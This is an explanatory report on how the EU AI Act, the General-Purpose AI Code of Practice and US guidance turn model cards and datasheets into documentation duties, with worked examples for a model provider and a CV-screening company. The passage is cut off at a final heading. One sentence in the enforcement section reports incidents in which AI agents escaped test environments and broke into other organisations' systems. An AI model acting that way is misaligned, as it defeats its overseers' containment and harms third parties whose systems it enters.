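# Model documentation in AI regulation and standards: the EU AI Act, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, NIST and the White House commitments

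## How model cards and datasheets became legal duties

Model documentation is the written record that accompanies an AI model or dataset. It describes what the model or dataset is, who made it and how, how well it performs and which uses to avoid. Its best-known forms, the model card and the datasheet, come from two 2018 research proposals. A model card is a short, structured report on a trained model's intended uses, test results and limitations. A datasheet is a structured record of why and how people made a dataset, what it contains and how others should use it.

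For several years, companies could choose whether to write model cards and datasheets. The AI Act, an EU regulation in force since August 2024, now requires many companies to keep records containing much of the same information. Developers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products, can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The main American texts are voluntary. They are guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023.

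### The two research proposals

Model cards began as a response to the late discovery of errors in AI models. Researchers had found systematic errors in commercial models for face detection, criminal justice and the filtering of toxic comments. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that these errors came to light only after companies had put the models to use and the people affected had reported their experiences. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, discovered that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. The documentation that came with such models, if any, told buyers very little about failures of this kind.

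Mitchell and colleagues proposed a one- or two-page record with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (conditions that may change performance, such as skin type), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The results section matters most. They wanted developers to report performance separately for each relevant group of people and for combinations of groups. To show why combinations matter, they cited a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The company had hired white women as secretaries and Black men for factory jobs. The judges reasoned that because it hired many women and many Black people, it could not have discriminated against Black women. Similarly, a test report with one figure for women and one for Black people can hide poor performance for Black women.

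One field in a model card is "out-of-scope uses", which Mitchell and colleagues modelled on warning labels for food and toys. One of their sample entries reads "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or piece of a word). This limit is specific and checkable, and a buyer could not learn it from an overall accuracy score.

Datasheets address problems one step earlier, in the data. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) compared a biased dataset to a faulty capacitor, whose effects spread through the whole circuit. Every electronic component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, and they proposed the same for datasets. Their questions cover a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. One composition question asks whether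 the dataset identifies subpopulations, such as by age or gender, and if so, how and in what proportions. If a company planned to train a hiring tool on old CVs, the answer might show that three quarters of the successful applicants were men, which the company would want to know before training. Gebru and colleagues cite Amazon, which cancelled an automated hiring system because it amplified gender bias in the tech industry.

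*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends that companies require a datasheet for every training dataset before adding it to their registry.

Both proposals still left their users a lot of freedom. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that details of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and wrote that a card should not force anyone to reveal proprietary techniques. Gebru and colleagues meant their questions mainly to prompt reflection. They wanted dataset creators to read the questions before collecting any data, opposed automating the answers, and stated that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains. Inspectors want something closer to proof, so making these documents a legal duty was bound to change their purpose.

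### From research papers to official texts

Annex IV of the AI Act lists what a company must put in the technical documentation of a high-risk AI system. These are systems used for purposes the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, or as safety components of certain regulated products. Point 2(d), as shown on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, includes "datasheets describing the training methodologies and techniques and the training data sets used". The Commission's original proposal of April 2021, reproduced in a Council of the EU paper with comments due in October 2021, already had the word "datasheets" in point 2(d). The adopted version differs only slightly, adding a general description of the datasets.

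The Annex's drafters probably borrowed from the research, but the evidence is circumstantial. The word "datasheet" is weak evidence because it was an ordinary engineering term long before 2018. Neither version of the Annex names Gebru, and the Annex also applies the term to training methods, which Gebru's datasheets do not cover. The overlap in content is better evidence. Point 2(d) covers provenance, selection, labelling and cleaning, which are close to the collection and preprocessing questions in Gebru's datasheet. Point 3 requires accuracy figures for the specific groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. This is the central idea of the model card, although the Annex never uses the term "model card".

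The Commission's own scientists studied existing documentation methods while the AI Act was under negotiation. In *Documenting high-risk AI*, Hupont, Micheli and colleagues (2023) compared these methods with the duties in the proposed Act and assessed whether the methods could become technical standards.

A broader review from the same group found where the methods fell short of what EU policy needed. Micheli, Hupont and colleagues (2023), in *The landscape of data and AI documentation approaches*, screened 2,237 papers and found 36 distinct approaches. Eighteen covered data alone, 4 covered models alone and 14 covered both. Few dealt with a complete system: the controls that let a human intervene, the hardware and software around the model, the setting in which people use it. The Act regulates high-risk systems, so this is a large gap. Developers were an intended audience for 32 of the 36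 approaches, and regulators for only 12. (The search started from six well-known papers, the model card and datasheet papers among them, so the counts describe that family of work better than they describe all record-keeping in AI.)

Researchers have since built documentation templates from the Act's text. Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues (2024), in *AI Cards*, proposed one for machine-readable records of AI systems and their risks. *TechOps* (2025) describes AI Cards and the similar "use case cards" as valuable but too limited to capture everything the Act requires, and offers another set of templates. *PASTA* (2026) describes "compliance cards", a machine-readable format that an algorithm uses to predict whether a system complies, whereas Gebru and colleagues intended documentation to involve slow, manual reflection.

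Meanwhile, uneven voluntary disclosure was giving legislators a reason to act. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, found that many developers said they followed Mitchell's paper, but what they published varied widely. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, with 67% from one web collection and 4.5% from the code site GitHub. For Llama 2, Meta disclosed only "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size, hardware or dataset construction, while BigScience, an open research project, published detailed sources for its model BLOOMZ. NTIA observed that readers could not tell whether a thin section reflected the system or an executive's decision to withhold information.

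Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist, and Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, led the work on the Transparency chapter of the EU's Code of Practice as chair and vice-chair. Bommasani had earlier led the Foundation Model Transparency Index (2023), which scored ten large developers on 100 indicators of what they disclosed about their models. The highest score was 54. The chapter's main product, the Model Documentation Form, gathers in one place the information the AI Act requires about a general-purpose model.

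Datasheets also contributed to the debate over the training-data summary that the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish. Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024), writing for the civil-society organisations Open Future and Mozilla, drafted a blueprint for the summary and said they had built on *Datasheets for Datasets*. The Commission later issued its own template.

### What happens to a company that ignores each text

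The consequences of ignoring these texts are very different, even though they have similar headings and fields.

The AI Act is law. A company that fails to keep the required documentation breaks it, and authorities can impose fines.

Signing the Code of Practice is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the underlying legal duty. It must find another way to persuade the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, that it complies. This probably means more work and less certainty than signing.

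Technical standards serve a similar purpose for high-risk systems. Once the EU cites a harmonised standard (a European standard written to support a law) in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply. A company may choose not to follow the standard, but Annex IV then requires it to describe in detail the solutions it chose instead. Companies have good reason to want standards because the Act's wording is broad. In the 2021 Council paper, one commenter objected to the duty to describe how a system interacts with other hardware and software: "This could lead to endless possibilities for the provider to describe." The legislators kept the duty and added interaction with other AI systems. ETSI, one of Europe's standards bodies, has since produced a report on a harmonised documentation scheme, which also covers the gaps between current schemes and the Act.

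A voluntary commitment, such as the companies' promises to the White House, carries no penalty of its own, but a company that breaks one risks its reputation and perhaps some customers. NIST's guidance is also voluntary, although voluntary texts sometimes become mandatory. NTIA called such work "a critical first step to standardization and possible regulatory development".

| Date | Event | Kind of instrument |
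|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | NIST publishes its AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary guidance |
| July 2023 | AI companies make commitments to the White House | Voluntary commitment |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | Law |
| July 2025 | The EU publishes the Code of Practice | Code that helps show compliance |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | Law |
| July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI amends the Act | Law |
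| July 2026 | NIST publishes draft documentation templates | Voluntary draft |
| August 2026 | EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin | Law |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment | Law |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products | Law |

The Act's duties take effect in stages. The public summary of training data became compulsory on 2 August 2025, a year after the Act entered into force, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. The AI Office could not enforce the duties of general-purpose model developers for another year. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for systems in products such as lifts or toys.

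### Model or system, which provider, which reader

Anyone documenting AI should first decide whether they are documenting a model or a system. A model is a trained component of a system, which is the complete application that people use and may contain several models along with an interface, filters and rules for human review. In an example from Meta, quoted by NTIA, the same kind of image classifier can be part of a system that flags harmful content or one that recommends posts. The classifier's model card would look much the same in both cases, but the risks would differ considerably.

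Under the AI Act, the provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. A contractor who writes the code for someone else's product is therefore usually not the provider. A company that builds a system on another company's general-purpose model is a downstream provider. It is responsible for its own system and depends on the model's provider for information.

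Different readers need different documentation. The technical documentation for a high-risk system is meant to give authorities and notified bodies (outside organisations that check compliance) what they need "to assess the compliance of the AI system", according to the text of Article 11 on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 11 Technical Documentation* page. A business customer needs to know how to integrate the product and where it fails. The public needs something shorter and plainer, which it has mostly not had. In a summary of the use case cards proposal, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that model cards and datasheets are typically written for technical practitioners, not for policymakers and citizens.

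Take two invented companies. The first, the model company, releases a language model with 73 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The second, the screening company, builds a system on that model which reads CVs and ranks applicants, and sells it to employers under its own name. The model company is the provider of a general-purpose model. The screening company is a downstream provider and also the provider of a high-risk system, since the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of high-risk use. If both sell in the EU, and no exemption applies, their main documents are these:

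| Company | Document | Reader | Duty begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Technical documentation of the model | AI Office and national authorities, on request | August 2025 |
| Model company | Information for companies that build on the model | Business customers, including the screening company | August 2025 |
| Model company | Summary of training data | The public | August 2025 |
| Screening company | Technical documentation of the system (Annex IV) | Authorities and notified bodies | December 2027 |
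| Screening company | Instructions for use | Employers that use the system | December 2027 |
| Screening company | EU declaration of conformity | Authorities | December 2027 |

The table lists no public model card. The model company may well publish one, and its customers in the United States will probably expect it, but the Act puts most of the card's contents in files the public does not see.

The screening company needs more than its supplier's documentation. Annex IV requires it to explain how it used or modified any pre-trained system from a third party, which requires information from the model company. It also has to report how accurately its product ranks applicants from different groups. The model company may never have tested its model on CVs, so the screening company will have to run those tests itself.

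## Documenting a general-purpose AI model under EU law

A company must first determine whether the AI Act treats its model as general-purpose. The Act defines these models by the range of tasks they can do and sets no minimum size. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, according to its *General FAQ*, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. A model above this threshold may still not count if it can do only a narrow range of tasks, and a versatile model may count even if its training took less computation. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively,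 but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### Working out which duties apply

The model company can estimate its own figure with a common rule of thumb: 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model makes its prediction, and four more when the training algorithm works out how to adjust it. Suppose the company trained its 73 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

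6 × (7.3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.6 × 10^24 operations

That is 66 times the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models, so the model almost certainly qualifies as one. It is also below 10^25, above which the Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk. If the company had trained the same model on twice as many tokens, the total would have been about 1.3 × 10^25. The company would then have had to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 or learning that it would. It could argue in its notification that the model does not match the most advanced ones, but the extra duties would apply unless the Commission agreed. The 10^25 threshold applies to cumulative computation, so the company should also count training it does after the main run.

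The screening company may want to fine-tune the model (train it a little further on its own data). It becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, it would normally have to document only its changes and the new data. The Code of Practice gives the company no right to the original model's computation figure. If the company cannot know or estimate that figure, the guidelines let it use a threshold of a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 if the original model has systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*). Fine-tuning on a million CVs of 1,000 tokens each would take about 4.4 × 10^20 operations, just over 1% of the lower threshold, and very few companies that adapt a model will come near it.

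An open-source developer need not prepare documentation for authorities or downstream providers if the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, the developer makes no money from it, and the weights, architecture and usage information are public. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so doubling the tokens would also end an open-source developer's exemption.

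Providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### What the provider has to write

Article 53(1) of the Act requires two sets of documentation. Point (a) covers technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities. Under Annex XI, this must at least describe the model's tasks and architecture, how the provider trained it and on what data, and how much computation and energy the training took. Point (b) covers information for downstream providers. The shorter list in Annex XII also covers the intended tasks, input and output formats, integration requirements and the origin of the training data, but omits computation and energy.

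Most large developers meet these duties through the Code of Practice. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its Transparency chapter, by Oliver and Bommasani (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, contains three measures:

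- Measure 1.1: write the documentation, update it when the model changes, and keep earlier versions until ten years after the model reached the market.
- Measure 1.2: publish contact details for requests, give downstream providers their part of the documentation, and answer their requests for further information within 14 days, save in exceptional circumstances.
- Measure 1.3: check the quality of the records and protect them from unintended changes.

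Signatories can fulfil Measure 1.1 by filling in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. Much of the form is short, with recommended lengths of 20 words on architecture, 200 on intended uses and 400 on the training process. The numerical fields probably take more preparation because they require hardware time and energy use. A company may struggle to reconstruct these figures a year later, so it should log both during training. A provider that cannot estimate its energy use because a cloud or hardware supplier withheld the data may enter "N/A", but should then disclose what kind of information it lacks.

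### Who sees which fields

Beside each field, the Form has boxes for the AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers. The Commission has already ticked them, so the company does not decide who receives which information. All three groups get the model's name and release dates, a description of its architecture, its acceptable use policy and intended uses, the broad sources of its data and an account of how the company cleaned that data. Only downstream providers get the instructions for integrating the model, including any hardware and software they need. Only the AI Office and national authorities are told why the company made its main design choices, how it selected its data, and what it did to detect illegal content or reduce bias.

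Downstream providers should receive their part of the model documentation without asking. The AI Office must submit a request that states its legal basis and purpose and covers only the items it strictly needs. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office, for example when checking a high-risk system whose maker did not build the underlying model.

For some figures, the level of detail also depends on the reader. The model company's entries would look like this:

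| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.3 × 10^10 | 50 to 100 billion | 50 to 100 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.5 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^13 | Nothing |
| Training computation | 6.6 × 10^24 | 10^24 | Nothing |
| Training time | Number of days | A range, such as 1 to 3 months | Nothing |
| Energy used in training | Megawatt-hours | Megawatt-hours | Nothing |

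The computation figure that national authorities receive is too coarse to be much use near the threshold of 10^25 operations. A company at 1.1 × 10^24 operations and one at 9.9 × 10^24 could both write 10^24. A company that rounded 6.6 × 10^24 to the nearest power of ten would write 10^25 and appear to have reached the threshold when it had not. This matters less because the AI Office gets the more precise number.

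The bias field is a bigger problem for the screening company, which has to report accuracy for different groups of applicants. The screening company would have to ask the model company separately how it dealt with bias in the training data, because it does not get that information through the Form.

### Where test results and limitations go

The Form has no field for known limitations or for test results, which are the most important part of a model card. The closest match is the field on intended uses, where a provider may describe either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts, and need not do both. The model company could fill in every field honestly without telling the screening company how often the model makes mistakes.

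This is hard to reconcile with the Act. Article 53(1)(a) includes "the results of its evaluation" in the technical documentation, and the information for downstream providers is meant to help them understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The Form follows Section 1 of Annex XI, which does not list evaluation results.

Customers can get some of this information by asking. Under Measure 1.2, signatories agree to supply further information that downstream providers need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to meet their own legal duties. The screening company could ask which languages the model handles badly, or whether anyone has compared its answers about men and women with the same qualifications. The 14-day limit makes this a useful right, although the model company cannot supply results from tests it never ran.

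Section 2 of Annex XI also requires providers of models with systemic risk to describe their evaluations, with the results, and their adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* places these duties under Measure 10.1 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Before release, signatories also send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report explaining what risks they found, how they reduced them and why they consider the model safe enough to release. All these duties apply to the model company at 1.3 × 10^25 operations, but not at 6.6 × 10^24. The detailed results would go mainly to the AI Office, as the Code provides for a public summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

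### The case for and against confidentiality

A job applicant rejected by the screening company's product has no right to read any of the Form, and neither does a journalist or an academic. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of it, but they can decline. Secrecy also makes errors harder to catch. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results.

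The usual objection to publishing the Form is that it would expose trade secrets. Competitors would learn how a company chose its data and designed its training, and companies that expected this might write as little as possible. Article 78 of the Act protects the confidentiality of what authorities receive, which should make companies more willing to be frank with them.

This is a good argument for keeping the training recipe private. It is a much weaker argument for withholding energy use or a list of intended uses, since a competitor would learn little from either. It also does not explain the absence of test results, which developers regularly publish to advertise their models.

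### The public summary of training data

The main document that every provider must publish is the summary of training data required by Article 53(1)(d), which is meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. As a compromise to protect trade secrets, legislators asked for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 107*). Providers fill in a template that the Commission issued in July 2025, covering public and private datasets, material collected from websites, user data, synthetic data and the removal of illegal content. Open Future, which had helped write a blueprint for the summary, complained in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission had replaced precise figures on dataset size and composition with broad ranges.

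Providers' early record on publishing training-content summaries was poor. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They found four from other providers, along with a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model that was not presented as the required summary. They scored all five on 242 points covering transparency (whether the information was clear and complete) and usefulness (whether a reader could act on it).

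| Document | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik (SpeakLeash) | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33% | 25% |

Where the template called for a statement on whether Microsoft had used public datasets, the Phi-4 document reads, "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The Apertus team, by contrast, filled in every field and marked those that did not apply.

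The scores measure how well a company filled in the template, not whether its answers are true, which the researchers could not check without access to the training data. One researcher did the scoring and another checked it, which is less reliable than two people scoring independently. The researchers also chose the weights, and Gahntz had co-written the civil-society blueprint, so they probably expected more detail than the Commission did. These limitations could not plausibly explain the gap in scores between Apertus and Phi-4.

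By August 2026 many more companies had published summaries. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the same project, reported 39, including some from Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. Quality had fallen, with average grades mostly C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Most providers named Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, without stating which of its dated versions they had used. No provider listed the websites it had crawled, although the template calls for this. A newspaper would usually still be unable to find out whether a company had trained on its articles.

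The lab also had trouble finding the summaries. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. Of the Chinese developers, only MiniMax appeared to have published one. The lab's preliminary estimate of about 20 missing summaries depends on disputed questions, such as whether two versions of a model need separate summaries.

### What developers write on Hugging Face

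Hugging Face is the largest site for sharing AI models, and developers there usually describe their work on a "repository card", the page that holds the model card. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, collected 4.2 million cards from repositories created by 2 September 2026, a month after fines became possible. They searched the text for the Act's name, abbreviation and number, which produced 2,000 matches. Two people then labelled every match independently, agreeing on 95% of them, and discarded irrelevant ones. (Some came from work on Arosi, a language whose international code is "aia".)

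Only 1,394 cards actually discussed the Act, or about one in 3,000. This share doesn't measure compliance, because more than half of the 4.2 million cards belong to datasets and demonstration apps, and many of the models are probably too small or too lightly modified for Article 53 to apply. A developer can also document a model properly without mentioning the Act, or keep the documentation private, as the Act allows.

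Of the 1,012 model cards that discussed the Act, 94% had a statement about compliance or responsibility, typically no longer than a paragraph. Some owners declared that their model complied, and others wrote that compliance was the user's responsibility. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues point out that readers cannot check such claims unless the owner identifies the documentation behind them. One owner argued that a model was not general-purpose because its training used less than 10^23 operations, but mistakenly attributed that number to the Act instead of the guidelines.

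### Enforcement

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models and order providers to correct problems. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. Mätzler interprets the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects providers to have their documentation ready.

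More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data summary or had not answered its informal questions. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too. The Commission may well test its powers over documentation on the summary first, because a missing summary is easy to prove.

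The best-known cases concern safety. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about incidents in which their AI agents escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing.

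OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code. The Commission's list had 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not on the list.

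## Documenting a high-risk AI system under EU law

The screening company must document more than the model company. Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to prepare technical documentation before putting the system on the market, and to keep it up to date. Under Article 18, the provider must keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the system reaches the market. Annex IV lists the minimum contents in nine points and, unlike NIST's draft templates, covers the complete system.

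The provider also needs the file for the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. For recruitment software, Article 43 lets the provider carry out this check itself, without a notified body. The screening company compares its file with the requirements, signs an EU declaration of conformity and starts selling the product. An authority may demand the file later, perhaps after a complaint, but quite possibly nobody outside the company will have read it before the product starts ranking applicants. Employers receive the instructions for use, but applicants receive neither the instructions nor the file.

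### What the system is and how the company built it

Point 1 is a general description that covers the system's purpose, its version, the hardware and software it needs, the forms in which the company sells it (such as a download or an online service), the interface recruiters see and the instructions for use.

The provider needs to word the system's intended purpose carefully, in its sales materials as well as in the file. The Act's definition of intended purpose, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes any use the provider describes in its sales materials. If the file describes a tool for ranking job applicants but a brochure recommends it for deciding whom to promote, promotion decisions become part of the intended purpose, and the provider needs evidence that the product works for those too.

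Point 2, on development, is the longest. The company has to explain the system's general logic, its main design choices and what it optimises for. The file should make clear, for example, whether the system was trained to predict whom recruiters hired in the past or who did well in the job. The company also describes the computing resources it used and its cybersecurity measures, and supplies a datasheet for its CVs.

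The company should also describe here, in advance, any changes it already plans, such as retraining the system every three months on new CVs. An unplanned change that affects compliance can count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new conformity assessment.

The European Commission's copy of the Annex says the company must keep test logs and reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". The signature, which has no counterpart in a model card, makes a named employee answerable for the figures. Because the records are dated, a company that ran no proper tests before release would have to forge a date to hide it.

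### Accuracy for each group of applicants

Suppose the screening company tests its product on 10,000 past applications. The system decides whether to shortlist each applicant, and the company counts a decision as correct if experienced recruiters made the same one.

| Group | Applications | Correct | Errors | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 8,000 | 7,360 | 640 | 92% |
| Smaller group | 2,000 | 1,640 | 360 | 82% |
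| All applicants | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |

A company that reported only the 90% overall accuracy would not meet point 3, which also requires accuracy by group. The overall figure is close to the larger group's because that group submits four fifths of the applications. From that figure alone, a reader could not tell that the system makes errors more than twice as often for the smaller group (18% against 8%).

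With samples this large, chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap, but it could be if a group were much smaller. With only 50 applicants, a score of 82% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The company should therefore report each group's size along with its score.

Testing by group requires data on who belongs to each group, and EU privacy law specially protects data on characteristics such as ethnicity or disability. Article 4a, added by the Digital Omnibus, allows companies to use this protected data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the company must also restrict access to the data, delete it after correcting the bias or when the retention period ends, and record why the data was needed.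 DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a position paper from a trade association for technology companies, objected that a fixed list of safeguards leaves too little flexibility for effective bias detection.

Point 4 requires the company to explain why its performance metrics are appropriate, and "share correct" is a poor metric for this product. If the recruiters considered only 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants suitable, a program that rejected everybody would also be 90% correct. The metric also combines two different errors, rejecting a suitable applicant and shortlisting an unsuitable one. If 200 people in the smaller group were suitable, the program could have wrongly rejected all or none of them and still made 360 errors.

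A better measure would be the share of each group's suitable applicants that the system shortlists. Even that depends on the recruiters' judgement. If they were prejudiced, a system that copied their prejudice would score well, so the company should explain how it decided who was suitable.

Point 3 also covers foreseeable harms, the input the system needs and the measures that let people oversee it. If recruiters can overrule a ranking but see only the top 20 names, they will not see a good applicant in 300th place. The company would have to explain how its interface deals with this.

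### Risks, changes and monitoring after release

The company describes its risk management under point 5, including the ten-point gap and anything it did about it, such as adding training data or having a person read a sample of the rejected CVs. Point 6 is a record of changes to the system over its life.

Point 7 lists the harmonised standards that the company applied, or the solutions it used instead. Point 8 is a copy of the signed declaration of conformity, so the company can complete the file only at the end of the assessment. Point 9 describes how the company will monitor performance after release. The screening company could sensibly plan to recalculate accuracy for each group on real applications at regular intervals, and decide in advance how large a drop would require action.

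### What the screening company can get from others

Some of the file can come from the model company, but the more important parts cannot.

| Part of the file | From the model company | From the screening company |
|---|---|---|
| General description | Model version, integration requirements | Purpose, interface, instructions for employers |
| Development and data | Architecture, intended uses, broad data sources | Ranking method, any fine-tuning, datasheet for its CVs |
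| Testing | Results it agrees to share | Signed tests of the finished product on CVs |
| Limits and risks | Known weaknesses, such as poorly supported languages | Accuracy by group, human oversight, risk management |
| After release | Notice of model updates, if agreed | Record of changes, monitoring plan |

Article 25(4) requires the two companies to make a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help that the screening company needs to comply. The agreement can require more than the Model Documentation Form provides, including what the model company did about bias. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt from this duty, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if their models are open-source. A screening company that downloaded an open model would therefore still need an agreement, and might have trouble finding anyone willing to sign one.

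A separate duty applies when one company repurposes another's finished system for a high-risk use. If a firm buys a general document-sorting product and resells it for ranking CVs, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the original maker must help it comply. The original Act already required this cooperation, and the Omnibus specified that it includes sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The maker can still avoid the whole duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Any maker with competent legal advice will probably do this, which makes the duty much weaker than it looks.

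### The Digital Omnibus and the delay

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for listed high-risk uses would have started to apply. It postponed those rules by 16 months, to December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2028.

It also let "small mid-caps" (broadly, companies with fewer than 750 employees) give the Annex IV information in a simplified form, as small and medium-sized enterprises already could. The Commission must provide the form and notified bodies must accept it, but Article 11 sets no deadline for the Commission to do so. A company that wants to simplify must use the official form, so it can't write its own short version in the meantime.

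The main argument for the delay was that the standards were not ready. The Commission requested them from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. The two bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026). DIGITALEUROPE added that several member states were still setting up their enforcement authorities and that companies typically need at least 12 months to adopt a standard after the EU cites it.

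Cost was another argument. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that a compliance assessment can take up to two and a half days, cost €7,500 per system and make up as much as 17% of an AI project's expenses. These estimates date from 2021, before legislators settled the Act's text. €7,500 would be a small expense for a company selling to hundreds of employers, but two and a half days seems far too little for the file described above.

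One argument against the delay is that job applicants will spend another 16 months being ranked by products whose makers need not keep an Annex IV file. The effect may last longer, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. DIGITALEUROPE, which supports this exemption, notes that under a recital in the Commission's proposal it would also cover later copies of the same type and model. On that reading, a screening company that made its first sale in November 2027 could keep selling the same version for years without the file, and the delay gives more companies time to do this.

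Companies can also produce much of the documentation Annex IV requires without standards. The screening company can already count errors by group, record where its CVs came from and sign its test reports. Standards matter more for deciding how accurate, robust or secure a system must be, and a company that guessed wrong might have to redo expensive work. That risk is a good reason to postpone some of the requirements, but a weak reason to postpone the basic records.

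Most of the standards are not yet available. CEN and CENELEC published the first, EN 18286, in July 2026. It covers quality management systems for organisations that provide AI, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The EU cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a regulation tracker. A company that follows the standard can therefore claim a presumption of compliance for its quality management, but the standard does not specify how accurate a CV-screening system should be. The other standards were still in development in October, so under point 7 a company writing its file now would have to describe most of its solutions in detail.

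*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published by the European Ombudsman on 27 November, reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the drafting of these standards more open.

### How far current documentation falls short

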